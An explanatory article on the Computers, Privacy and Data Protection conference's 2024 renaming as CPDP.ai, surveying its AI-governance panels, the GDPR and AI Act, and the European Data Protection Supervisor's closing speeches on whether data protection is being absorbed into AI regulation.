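# CPDP's renaming as CPDP.ai and its turn to AI governance

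## What CPDP is and why it changed its name

Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) is a yearly conference in Brussels where academics, regulators, companies and campaigners debate the rules on personal information. For the 17th edition, from 22 to 24 May 2024, the organisers renamed it CPDP.ai, adding artificial intelligence to the name, and made AI governance the theme. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that determine how people build, use and supervise AI. The organisers kept the new name for 2025 but had gone back to "CPDP Conference" by 2026.

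### The conference and its organisers

According to CPDP, research groups at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the Université de Namur and Tilburg University founded it in 2007. The French computer science institute INRIA and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research joined later, and about twenty academic centres now support it. Paul De Hert, its founder and director, belongs to the research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Six of the 19 people who coordinated panels in 2024 also came from LSTS. Privacy Salon, a Belgian non-profit association, is the legal organiser and handles the money.

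Outside partners and sponsors run most of the panels. Under CPDP's published funding rules, partners pay a fee for each panel, because panellists attend free, and sponsors pay for visibility. The largest sponsorship package costs €36,000. No sponsor may cover more than 7.5% of the conference's costs, and private companies together may cover no more than 49%. A programming committee makes the final decision on every panel and can add speakers to an unbalanced one, and a scientific committee of academics oversees its decisions. Under this arrangement, the 2024 programme included Apple and Microsoft as well as the consumer federation BEUC and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19. Because outside groups run most of the panels, CPDP's organisers steer the debate largely through the yearly theme and the call for panels, so a change in either affects what is discussed.

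### The GDPR and the AI Act

Most arguments at CPDP trace back to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right distinct from privacy, so it extends to information that is not secret or intimate. An organisation that uses personal data needs a lawful ground, such as consent or a contract, and may collect only what its stated purpose requires. People can ask to see their data, correct it and in some cases have it erased. They also have a right, with exceptions, not to have important decisions about them made by a machine alone.

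Independent data protection authorities in each member state enforce the GDPR. They can investigate an organisation, order it to stop, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads the case. The European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, issues guidance and settles disputes between them. Critics have long complained that cross-border cases take too long, and the EU has since passed extra procedural rules for them.

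The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used, whether or not personal data is involved. The European Commission's *AI Act* explainer sets out four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers. These are legal, but their makers must manage the risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. Some organisations that use them must first assess how they may affect people's rights (a "fundamental rights impact assessment"). Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act sets no rules for the fourth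 level, which covers all other systems.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are hard to fit into a scheme that regulates AI by its use, because one model can have thousands of uses. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The chapter sorts models by capability. Every provider must publish a summary of its training material. Open-source models get some relief from other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks as defined in the Act.

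Enforcement is split, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles general-purpose models, and national authorities handle other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which already oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also supervises their AI. Each member state had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of contacts covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. After an amendment that year, the high-risk rules will follow in December 2027 and August 2028.

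A tool that ranks job applicants comes under both the GDPR and the AI Act. A data protection authority can ask whether the employer had a lawful ground for using the applicants' data and whether a human made the decision. A market surveillance authority, a type of body that otherwise checks product safety, will be able to ask whether the maker tested and documented the tool properly. A member state may give both jobs to its data protection authority, though for most systems the AI Act does not require this. For conference participants, many of whom had spent years working on the GDPR, this raised the questions of who would be in charge and whether enforcement of the AI Act would have the same weaknesses as enforcement of the GDPR.

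### AI on the programme before 2024

AI had been CPDP's theme twice before the conference added it to its name. Privacy Salon's *CPDP 2017*, the announcement of the tenth edition, gives "Artificial Intelligence" as the overarching theme, under the title "The Age of Intelligent Machines". The GDPR did not yet apply, and the programme covered its implementation as well as algorithmic decision-making and the ethics of AI.

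CPDP went further in 2020, titling that year's edition "Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence". CPDP's *Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence* page lists 84 panels and a book of the same name, which Hart Publishing published in 2021. The call for panels, which LSTS posted in 2019, already covered much of what the conference would debate under its new name. In it, LSTS asked whether the GDPR was "the panacea" for the legal problems of AI. It also asked how useful the idea of personal data still was when systems look for hidden patterns and affect whole groups instead of identified individuals, which is a difficulty for a law built around the identifiable person. The suggested topics ranged from facial recognition and deepfakes to legal personhood for AI. LSTS even asked whether AI was the right frame for discussing data-driven technology, a doubt that applies equally to the later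 renaming.

Wojciech Wiewiórowski closed the 2020 edition as European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In *CPDP 2020* (Wiewiórowski, 2020), he congratulated the team on record registrations and reminded them that data protection law was turning fifty, counting from the 1970 statute of the German state of Hesse.

The next three themes did not name AI. CPDP's archive gives the sequence:

| Edition | Dates | Theme | Size |
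|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25–27 January | The Age of Intelligent Machines | 1,024 registrations |
| 2018 | 24–26 January | The Internet of Bodies | 1,110 registrations |
| 2019 | 30 January–1 February | Data Protection and Democracy | 1,289 registrations |
| 2020 | 22–24 January | Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence | 1,401 registrations |
| 2021 | 27–29 January (online) | Enforcing Rights in a Changing World | over 1,300 attendees |
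| 2022 | 23–25 May | Data Protection & Privacy in Transitional Times | over 1,400 attendees |
| 2023 | 24–26 May | Ideas that Drive Our Digital World | over 1,400 registrations |
| 2024 | 22–24 May | To Govern or To Be Governed, That Is the Question | 1,367 guests |

AI had remained a subject at CPDP in between. *Ideas that Drive Our Digital World*, the 2023 programme, opens with a foreword by Bianca-Ioana Marcu, then managing director, and Thierry Vandenbussche, then in charge of arts and events. They mention experts' calls to pause AI development, and the first question they put to participants is how to build AI systems that people can trust. The first panel in the main hall that year was on global AI governance, and European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, ran a panel on what the draft AI Act would mean for migrants. The 2024 name therefore gave more prominence to a subject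 that CPDP had covered for at least seven years.

### How CPDP became CPDP.ai

The headline of Privacy Salon's *CPDP2024*, the 2024 call for panels, includes the words "New identity". The deadline was 8 December 2023. The text under the headline covers only the theme, refers to the event as "CPDP2024" and never uses ".ai".

The central question of the 2024 call is "Is AI governable?" The organisers also ask who should govern AI and what AI may itself govern. They ask whether experience in data protection can help with AI, and what lawmakers and regulators can learn from the "continuing struggles" to put the GDPR into practice, so as not to repeat its mistakes. Other questions are how supervisory authorities from different fields could work together and whom the complexity of AI shuts out. In the 2020 call, written in 2019, the organisers asked whether the GDPR could solve the legal problems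 of AI by itself. By late 2023 they treated it as a source of lessons, some of them unhappy, for a separate law. The obvious reason for the change is that there was no AI Act to discuss in 2019. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the 2024 call mentions it by name.

The suffix came into use unevenly. Privacy Salon later ran the same text under the heading *CPDP.ai 2024* but kept "CPDP2024" in the body. CPDP's news list uses "CPDP2024" for the preliminary programme and "CPDPai2024" only for the thank-you message after the event. The organisers apparently chose the theme before they chose the name, or at least before they were ready to use it.

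The conference also changed venue when it changed its name, for reasons unrelated to AI. It left Les Halles de Schaerbeek, the cultural centre that had housed it for many years, for Tour & Taxis, a former freight complex. In the foreword to CPDP's 2024 programme, De Hert and Vandenbussche explain that Les Halles would from then on concentrate on its cultural programme, and that in May it was hosting the Kunstenfestivaldesarts, a Brussels arts festival. CPDP had met in January until 2021, and its switch to spring created a clash with the festival. They write that the community "was compelled to find a new home", though they welcome the extra space, the quiet corners and the parking.

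The graphic design also changed. The foreword says only that it "needed an update" and that, like the title, it stays loyal to the past while embracing the future. Nick Van Hee was the designer, as in 2023. For the cover, the organisers chose "Regulate" by the artist Vladan Joler, who also gave the opening keynote.

De Hert and Vandenbussche write that CPDP has "for once" amended its acronym, which now stands for computers, privacy, data protection and artificial intelligence. The only reason they give is that they drew inspiration from "the pulse of the times", and that whether to govern or be governed had never been a more pertinent question. They add that the conference "does not change its priorities", which they define as bringing academics, lawyers, policymakers, industry and civil society together on independent and respectful terms. This describes how people meet, so it would hold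 whatever the panels were about. On the subject matter, they say only that privacy and data protection remain ever more important. A separate one-day event offers some outside support for that claim. CPDP, the EDPS and the Council of Europe launched CPDP Data Protection Day in January 2024, keeping the old subject in its name, and about 600 people attended.

### The timing

The renaming coincided closely with the last stages of the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the political agreement between the Council and the Parliament to 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) gives 8 December; the negotiators finished late that night. CPDP's call for panels also closed on 8 December, so people were proposing sessions on the Act before they could know its final compromises. The Council gave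 its final approval on 21 May 2024, and CPDP.ai held its opening night at six that evening. The Act entered into force on 1 August.

The match on 21 May was luck. The call had set the conference for 22 to 24 May before there was a political agreement, let alone a date for the final vote, and CPDP had also held an opening night on the eve of the conference in earlier years. The broader fit was less accidental. Anyone following the negotiations in autumn 2023 could expect a law, or a very public failure to agree on one, by the following spring, and the organisers pointed to the "upcoming AI Act" when they chose their theme. The Act probably also prompted the new name, but De Hert and Vandenbussche do not mention it in their foreword, and CPDP gave no reason when it told journalists in 2025 that it had added "ai" the year before.

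The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF at CPDP.ai 2024* (2024) attributes the new acronym to recent developments in assessing and regulating AI. This account has some weight because its editor, Marcu, had been CPDP's managing director a year earlier, though by then she was writing for another organisation. Leiden University, a long-standing conference partner, goes further in *eLaw at CPDP.ai 2024* (2024), saying the purpose was to draw attention to AI regulation "beyond privacy". De Hert and Vandenbussche had presented AI as an addition to the conference's old subjects and never suggested moving past them.

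## The 2024 edition: what was debated about AI

The first edition under the new name had 1,367 guests of 50 nationalities, 89 panels and 42 workshops, according to CPDP's *To Govern or to Be Governed, That Is the Question* (2024). The 2023 edition was about as large, with 89 panels in the regular slots of CPDP's timetable, but far fewer of them were about AI.

### Counting the AI panels

Titles give a rough measure of the change. Suppose a main-programme panel counts as an AI panel if its title contains "AI", "AIA" (for AI Act), "artificial intelligence" or any form of "algorithm", and workshops, films and book sessions do not count. The two programmes then compare as follows:

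| Edition | Panels | AI panels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89 | 14 | 16% |
| 2024 | 89 | 53 | 60% |

The 2023 figures leave out one lunchtime session and one evening session, and one Mozilla panel has no title in the timetable. These gaps could not change the result much.

The count of titles misses some of the AI debates in CPDP's 2024 programme, including panels on facial recognition and deepfakes and an academic session in which three of the four papers were about AI. It also includes panels that were mainly about something else. Six of the 53 titles attach AI to another subject with a phrase such as "in the age of AI", including the title of Apple's panel on headsets and other wearable devices. Without those six, and two similar titles from 2023, the share is 53% in 2024 and 13% in 2023. Organisers were also answering a call for panels about AI, which gave them a reason to put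 "AI" in their titles. Relabelling probably explains some of the increase, but not most of it.

### The opening night

In 2023 the opening night had dealt with the cashless society and with surveillance. In 2024 it was entirely about AI. One of the co-organisers was the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group that wants AI policy to rest on fundamental rights and was launching its European branch. CAIDP Europe gave four awards:

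- The Italian data protection authority won the government award for its investigations of generative AI systems.
- The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Alessandro Mantelero won the academic award for their collective call to put a fundamental rights impact assessment into the AI Act.
- European Digital Rights won the civil society award for "Reclaim Your Face", a campaign against biometric mass surveillance.
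- The journalist Luca Bertuzzi won the business award for his coverage of the negotiations on the AI Act and on the Council of Europe's AI convention.

The Italian authority won a prize for AI policy for raising concerns about ChatGPT under the GDPR, which is a data protection law.

Vladan Joler's keynote, "Conquer – Enclose – Extract – Exploit", dealt with the territories and resources behind AI. His work treats data as something companies extract, much as they extract minerals. The organisers chose the role of individuals in governing AI as the topic for the discussion afterwards. They pointed to two articles of the AI Act, one giving people a right to an explanation of some decisions and the other requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. They also raised the tension between individual rights and the regulation of systemic risk. The AI Act mostly imposes duties on the companies that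 make and use AI, whereas much of the GDPR gives people rights they can invoke.

### Supervision and redress

The programme shows what each panel's organisers planned to ask. Recordings of most sessions and written accounts of several show what the speakers said.

The Dutch data protection authority, which had recently also begun coordinating the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands, ran two panels. The first was about what organisations could do while the rules were still unclear. The second was about general tools that a company builds and rents out online to thousands of organisations. The company is far from where people use the tool, the organisations cannot properly examine it, and the regulator cannot keep up with all the uses. The authority planned to present the results of a national algorithm audit, which it described as the first of its kind. The description also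 lists contributions from the Dutch interior ministry and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but neither is on the list of speakers, so the plan apparently changed before printing.

Other organisers asked which regulator should do this work. A project at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel warned of confusion if some member states put their data protection authorities in charge of the AI Act and others created new bodies. The Dutch Open Universiteit stated in its description that enforcement of the GDPR "did not fully deliver". It listed similarities between the two laws, including national supervisors, a European board and fines based on turnover, and asked whether lawmakers had learned anything from the GDPR.

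BEUC, the European consumer federation, looked at enforcement from the point of view of the person harmed. It noted that the AI Act puts specific duties on only some systems. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who spoke on the Open Universiteit's panel, puts high-risk systems at an estimated 5% to 15% of the total in *The AI Act*. For everything else, consumers depend mostly on other laws, such as those on product safety and liability. BEUC's main worry was the burden of proof. A claimant had to show that a system was defective or broke the rules, which is hard when nobody outside the company can see how it works. A separate EU directive on AI liability was meant to help, but it had stalled.

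The University of Vienna held a mock trial on the same difficulty. In the scenario, patients who received the wrong treatment for prostate cancer sue the company whose AI made the diagnosis. There is no evidence that the doctors did anything wrong. Participants had to argue whether the company's technology caused the harm, with its data handling and transparency under scrutiny.

### AI in public administration

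Proof is harder still when the defendant is the state and the citizen does not know that it used an algorithm. In *Accountable, trustworthy, and ethical AI in public administration*, an article for the website The Security Distillery, Tripeni (2024) reports what speakers on four panels said about this. Tijmen Wisman of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam spoke of "secret blacklists" that people cannot challenge. Migle Laukyte of Universitat Pompeu Fabra argued that unexplained algorithmic decisions are incompatible with the right to good administration, which protects people against decisions given without reasons. In her view, such systems can add a "layer of complexity to keep citizens out".

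Anni Ojajärvi of Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, asked whether developers or users should be responsible. Nobody is responsible if developers successfully argue that they only built a tool and did not control its use, and users successfully argue that they had no control over how it worked.

Several speakers doubted that the technology was the main problem. Mirko Tobias Schäfer of Utrecht University discussed the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. He said political pressure had made civil servants take the data at face value, so the failure was not strictly technical. Ojajärvi described developers who arrive with a solution and ask the agency to find a problem for it. Minna Ruckenstein of the University of Helsinki said social workers know how to do their jobs and only ask for tools that help with information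 overload. If these speakers are right, an agency should ask whether it needs a system before it asks whether the system is fair, because certifying a system does not correct a bad choice about where to use it.

Diletta Huyskes of the University of Milan said that Italy had not yet had an AI failure because it had no public debate about AI. She seems to have meant that any failures had gone unnoticed. Ruckenstein agreed that many failures go unseen. Tripeni combines remarks from separate sessions, so people who seem to be answering each other sometimes were not.

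### Impact assessments

A fundamental rights impact assessment is meant to catch such problems before anyone uses the system. The AI Act requires one from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from companies that use AI to rate borrowers or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect and what harm it could do to them. They must also say who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

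The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and organisations can build on it for the newer rights assessment, which is wider. If a welfare office wants software that flags possible fraud, a data protection assessment would concentrate on the personal data, its security and the risks of using it. The rights assessment would also have to cover, for instance, whether the software targets single mothers or migrants and whether people could lose their income before they can appeal.

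Utrecht University's workshop showed that organisations could assess an algorithm's impact on fundamental rights without waiting for the AI Act. The university's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) had been in use in the Netherlands for over two and a half years. The trainers had led more than 20 assessments in government institutions, on systems ranging from simple decision trees to complex AI. Participants worked through a realistic case over two session slots.

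The French data protection authority, CNIL, wanted to go further. Its panel considered an assessment that would also cover the economic effects of AI, and asked how to weigh costs and benefits against fundamental rights and safety. This is contentious because a cost-benefit analysis can justify harm to a few people if many others gain enough, and fundamental rights exist partly to prevent that. But an assessment that ignores benefits gives no reason to use any system that carries a risk. CNIL also asked when the assessment should take place and who should do it, which matters because the AI Act gives the job to the organisation that wants to use the system.

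Speakers at a panel run by ENCRYPT, an EU-funded research project, discussed the new duty. The Future of Privacy Forum, which had a speaker there, reports that they focused on procedural safeguards for AI-driven decisions and on lessons from the GDPR. It does not record how far they agreed.

### General-purpose models and the training threshold

An assessment by the user works only if the user knows what the system is for and roughly how it behaves. Both are difficult to know with general-purpose models. Microsoft's panel discussed how the AI Act identifies the most powerful of these models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the law presumes a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The conference programme misprints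 the threshold as a value below 10^25. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

Engineers estimate the training total by multiplying three numbers: the model's parameters (the values that it adjusts as it learns), the tokens of training text (words or pieces of words), and six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

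6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations,

which is under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 and puts it over. In hardware terms, a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate in 2024, would need almost 800 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand of them would need about a month.

This measure is attractive because developers can calculate it before they start training, but it measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do. With better data or methods, a developer can get the same capabilities from less computation, and a model below the threshold may have far more users than one above it. Microsoft's panel planned to examine other criteria that the authorities may consider, including the number of users, the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. These also have problems, since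 nobody knows the number of users until after release. The panel also asked how far research on reliable performance tests had progressed, which would be a more direct solution. Microsoft, which develops models and is OpenAI's largest investor, had an obvious stake in the answer. It invited speakers from the European Commission, the Oxford Internet Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the think tank RAND.

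Université Grenoble Alpes brought OpenAI, Google and CNIL together to discuss what the GDPR already required of the same models. Its questions were more basic: what lawful ground a company has for training on people's data, what the duty to keep data accurate means for a chatbot that makes false statements about someone, and how a company can erase a person's data from a model already trained on it. The EDPS took up the lack of openness about training data. Its *CPDP* (2024) announces two panels, on open-source AI and on the meaning of personal data in the time of AI. The first was to discuss whether greater openness would help protect people's rights, given that researchers had recovered personal data from finished models.

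### Who writes the standards

The AI Act states many of its requirements in broad terms, and technical standards fill in the details. If a company follows the official European standards, its system is presumed to comply, so the people who write those standards have a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee, JTC 21.

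ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, asked who governs that process. The Commission had told the standards bodies to include groups such as consumers and trade unions, and JTC 21 had set up a task group on inclusiveness. ANEC planned to have its panel rate the result from 1 to 5. The speakers included the European trade union confederation, a representative of small businesses and Sebastian Hallensleben of JTC 21.

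The consultancy EY ran a workshop on the same problem. EY noted that most of the experts who write standards work for large private organisations, while the people the law is meant to protect are largely absent because they lack the time and money. EY is itself a large private organisation, but it put a trade unionist and a children's rights advocate on its panel and intended to pass the results on to JTC 21.

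Even with better representation, it would remain unclear whether a technical standard can protect a fundamental right. The ADAPT Centre at Trinity College Dublin asked in 2023 whether standards for the AI Act were "legitimate and sufficient", and returned to their sufficiency in 2024. A standard can specify how to test for errors, but deciding what error rate is acceptable in an asylum case is a legal and political judgement. ADAPT's panel looked to regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision, for evidence to revise the standards. It also pointed to the risk that countries and sectors would draw different lessons from the sandboxes and so fragment the common market that the standards are supposed to support.

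### Rules beyond the EU

The worry about fragmentation was greater at world level. The Future of Privacy Forum devoted its own panel to the possibility of an international law on AI, and its account records a position for each speaker:

- Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group, said that Brazil's approach was more strongly based on rights than the EU's. It includes specific concepts of vulnerability and protections for vulnerable groups, and takes account of inequalities of power within Brazil.
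- Gregory Smolynec, deputy commissioner at Canada's privacy regulator, described a plan to get the most out of existing privacy laws while promoting innovation.
- Emma Redmond, a lawyer at OpenAI, called global harmonisation crucial and wanted regulators to find common ground between their laws.
- Audrey Plonk of the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies, said that countries first had to agree on terms. Several regional laws had already adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system.

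Plonk's proposal is the most modest of the four and the easiest to combine with the others. Bioni's and Redmond's are harder to reconcile, because a law that fits Brazil's particular inequalities will differ more from other countries' laws, and a company that operates worldwide would prefer one set of rules. The account does not record whether the two argued about this.

On a KU Leuven panel, Christina Michelakaki of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that national laws within the EU, such as Italy's draft AI bill, could add duties that apply in only one country.

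Brazil was unusually prominent at CPDP.ai. Besides Bioni's appearance, two panels compared Brazil's AI bill with the EU's law, and a third compared AI strategies in four Latin American jurisdictions. A separate event on Brazil took place two days before the conference. The organisers of one of these panels, at the Polytechnic University of Turin, complained that people usually take "transatlantic dialogue" to mean dialogue between Europe and the United States.

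### Who ran the AI panels

Universities and research projects ran more of the 53 AI panels than anyone else:

| Organisers | AI panels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research projects | 21 | KU Leuven, University of Helsinki, ADAPT Centre |
| Campaigners, think tanks, professional bodies and other associations | 17 | BEUC, ARTICLE 19, AlgorithmWatch, Mozilla |
| Companies | 7 | Apple, EY, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Workday |
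| Public authorities and agencies | 6 | EDPS (2), Dutch authority (2), CNIL, Europol's data protection network |
| CPDP and CPDP Latin America | 2 | |

The companies' overall share was small, but they had four of the ten AI panels in the main hall. CPDP lists all seven companies among its platinum and premier sponsors, which may help to explain why they had so many panels there. The EDPS is on the same list.

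The companies' panels differed in their speakers and topics. On Microsoft's panel about systemic risk, the moderator was the only person from Microsoft. Meta's panel, on whether current data protection debates fitted the EU's economic ambitions, had nobody from a regulator or a campaign group. Google's panel, on complying with the GDPR and the AI Act while continuing to innovate, included an official from the European Data Protection Board's secretariat. TikTok's panel was mostly about international data transfers, with a final question about AI.

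### The older subjects

CPDP's own AI panel asked whether AI might be an "existential threat", meaning a threat to the survival of privacy and data protection as ideas, rather than to humanity. The conference still gave both subjects plenty of room, as 36 panels did not have AI in their titles and several disputes that had occupied CPDP for years continued.

Two panels dealt with transfers of personal data to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, finding that American intelligence agencies had disproportionate access to Europeans' data and that Europeans lacked an effective remedy in the United States. In July 2023 the Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework. The Georgia Institute of Technology's panel examined whether the American reforms had fixed both problems. Its organisers expected another challenge involving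 Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases had ended the first two arrangements.

Schrems also spoke on a panel about "pay or okay", organised by his group, noyb. Under this model, a website lets users choose between accepting the use of their data for advertising and paying a fee. Meta adopted it in 2023, charging up to €250 a year. noyb asked whether people can sell a fundamental right by giving consent. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, put the opposite case in a workshop, asking what it would mean for a privacy regulator to make a company provide a service below cost.

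noyb's other session, on GDPR procedure, was a workshop on the draft rules for cross-border cases. Six years after the GDPR began to apply, noyb wrote, there was still no common understanding of basic procedural rights. Participants were to look for ways to sabotage the procedures that the Commission and the Parliament had proposed, and then to repair them.

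## How participants received the change

Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gave the fullest public response to the new name when he closed the conference on 24 May 2024. The EDPS traditionally gives the closing remarks at CPDP, and Wiewiórowski was in his fifth year in the post. His office was also involved in the conference, having organised two of the panels and provided the drinks on the first evening.

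### The closing speech

Wiewiórowski (2024), in *Devising a trajectory towards a just and fair future*, said he had "a sort of inner crisis" when he first heard that CPDP had become CPDP.ai. He asked the audience what the name was supposed to mean and whether data protection had become just a subset of AI. He also asked whether the discussion of ethics had revived and what future privacy and data protection had.

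He answered the first question with a clear no. AI runs on data, he said, and some companies refuse to treat much of it as personal because they claim to have aggregated or anonymised it. He therefore saw the two fields as closely linked, but said data protection would neither merge with AI nor disperse into it. He feared that confusing data protection with the "AI hype" could end data protection as a fundamental right.

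His reasons all concerned the AI Act. Lawmakers had framed it as internal market legislation for selling AI systems, which he called completely different from a tool for protecting fundamental rights. He saw no serious answers in it on how to protect those rights. He also said its enforcement would lack some of the safeguards of data protection law, such as the independence of the supervisory authority.

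He said that a law can permit or ban particular uses of a technology but will not always settle what is ethical. Only a few large firms can develop and deploy AI at scale, and the people affected by their decisions have no say in them. He thought the EU's newer laws on digital markets and online services would help but would not bring the rethinking of market structure he wanted.

His third answer was the longest, and it was more about the GDPR than about AI. He was worried about new laws that claim to leave the GDPR untouched and then make exceptions to it. His example was the European Health Data Space, a scheme for sharing medical records. It gives people a right to opt out of the reuse of their records for other purposes, such as research, but member states may override that right. With enough exceptions, he warned, the GDPR could become a "dead branch". He did not think it perfect or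 permanent, but he wanted lawmakers to change it openly if they changed it at all. He saw three possible futures:

- **Nothing changes.** Data protection authorities defend their territory and step up enforcement, so that other regulators do not take over their work.
- **Only enforcement changes.** The GDPR's substance stays the same, and the regulators for data protection, AI and competition work together as equals.
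- **Both change.** Lawmakers revise the GDPR and fit the EU's various data laws into one coherent set. They might adapt the rules to an internet that a few companies control, or they might dilute people's protections further.

He did not choose between them, but he said that change would come eventually, which leaves little room for the first.

He was not attacking the organisers, and he thanked them for laying the basis for an interesting debate merely by changing the name. He added that they might be anticipating something that would happen in a few years or was already happening. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the two fields will not merge, because if the new name reflects the future, that would suggest AI is absorbing data protection. He probably meant the claim more as an appeal than as a forecast, since he also told the audience that they must defend the identity of data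 protection, which would be unnecessary if it were safe.

### Do his reasons hold?

Wiewiórowski's first reason holds as a description of how lawmakers built the Act. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, so every EU law names its legal basis. The AI Act has two, both in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the internal market, and Article 16 allows it to protect personal data. Article 16 is the basis for only a few of the Act's rules, on police use of biometric systems and on police predictions about individuals. Article 114 is the basis for the rest. The amending law of July 2026, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites only Article 114. The legal article *Fundamental Rights Impact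 Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* likewise finds that the duties on makers of high-risk systems serve mainly internal market aims.

Although the Act rests on the treaty's internal market provision, its first article lists a high level of protection for fundamental rights among its purposes, alongside the internal market. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha presents the Act as a response to the harm AI can do to individuals and society (Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*). Data protection law shows more clearly that a law with this legal basis can protect rights. The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, also rested on the internal market provision, but it gave people rights over their data and required independent authorities to enforce them. The legal basis shows only which power the EU used, so one has to read the individual rules to see how much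 they protect.

His claim that the Act has no serious answers on fundamental rights is too strong. Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and Malgieri and Mantelero had won their award on the opening night for work on this duty. The Act also bans some practices outright and lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation on high-risk systems.

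These answers have gaps. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* shows that the duty excludes systems for critical infrastructure, and ordinary private employers that use AI to sort job applications are also exempt. Article 27 does not require organisations to drop a system if the assessment's results are bad. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI affects others too. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* says that member states may ask for more than Article 27 does, so the duty could become stricter in some countries.

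The duty has also yet to take effect, because the 2026 amendment delayed it along with the other high-risk rules. The amendment also lets organisations copy relevant parts of their data protection assessment into the new one. That saves work, but it could encourage them to treat the new, wider assessment as a version of the data protection one.

He was partly right about independence. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have enough staff who understand data protection and fundamental rights. The GDPR sets a stricter standard of "complete independence", under which an authority takes no instructions from anyone, chooses its own staff and has its own budget. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled against Germany, Austria and Hungary for falling short of it. Under the AI Act's looser standard, a government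 could more easily give AI supervision to an agency under one of its ministries.

But under Article 74(8) of the Act, a member state must appoint either its data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions of independence to supervise high-risk systems in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections. A person whom the police wrongly flag as a risk therefore has the kind of supervisor that Wiewiórowski wanted, but a job applicant whom an employer's software wrongly rejects may not.

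The 2026 amendment has since strengthened his case in one respect. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes the EU's laws and promotes its AI industry.

His prediction that data protection will not merge into AI cannot be tested in the same way, though the Act gives it some support. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions. One of them lets companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. In 2024 this applied only to makers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment extended it, under strict conditions, to organisations that use those systems and to makers and users of other AI. This resembles the creeping exceptions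 he complained about, although this one serves another fundamental right, non-discrimination.

### The 2025 speech

In his closing remarks a year later, *The World Is Watching* (23 May 2025), Wiewiórowski (2025) repeated that data protection had not turned into "everything AI" and that its identity needed defending. He greeted the audience as "CPDP.ai guests survivors" but made no further comment on the name.

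His view of the AI Act had softened. In 2024 he had found no serious answers in it. Now he described it as a set of additional safeguards on top of data protection law, and said that both the Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI should be welcomed as efforts to strengthen people's rights. He added that they would achieve this only as part of a wider legal framework that still applied in full, including labour and consumer law. The two positions are compatible, since a law can be inadequate alone but useful as an addition, and he did not explain the change in emphasis. By then the Act was in force and several of his colleagues across Europe were preparing to apply it, so there was less to gain from dismissing it.

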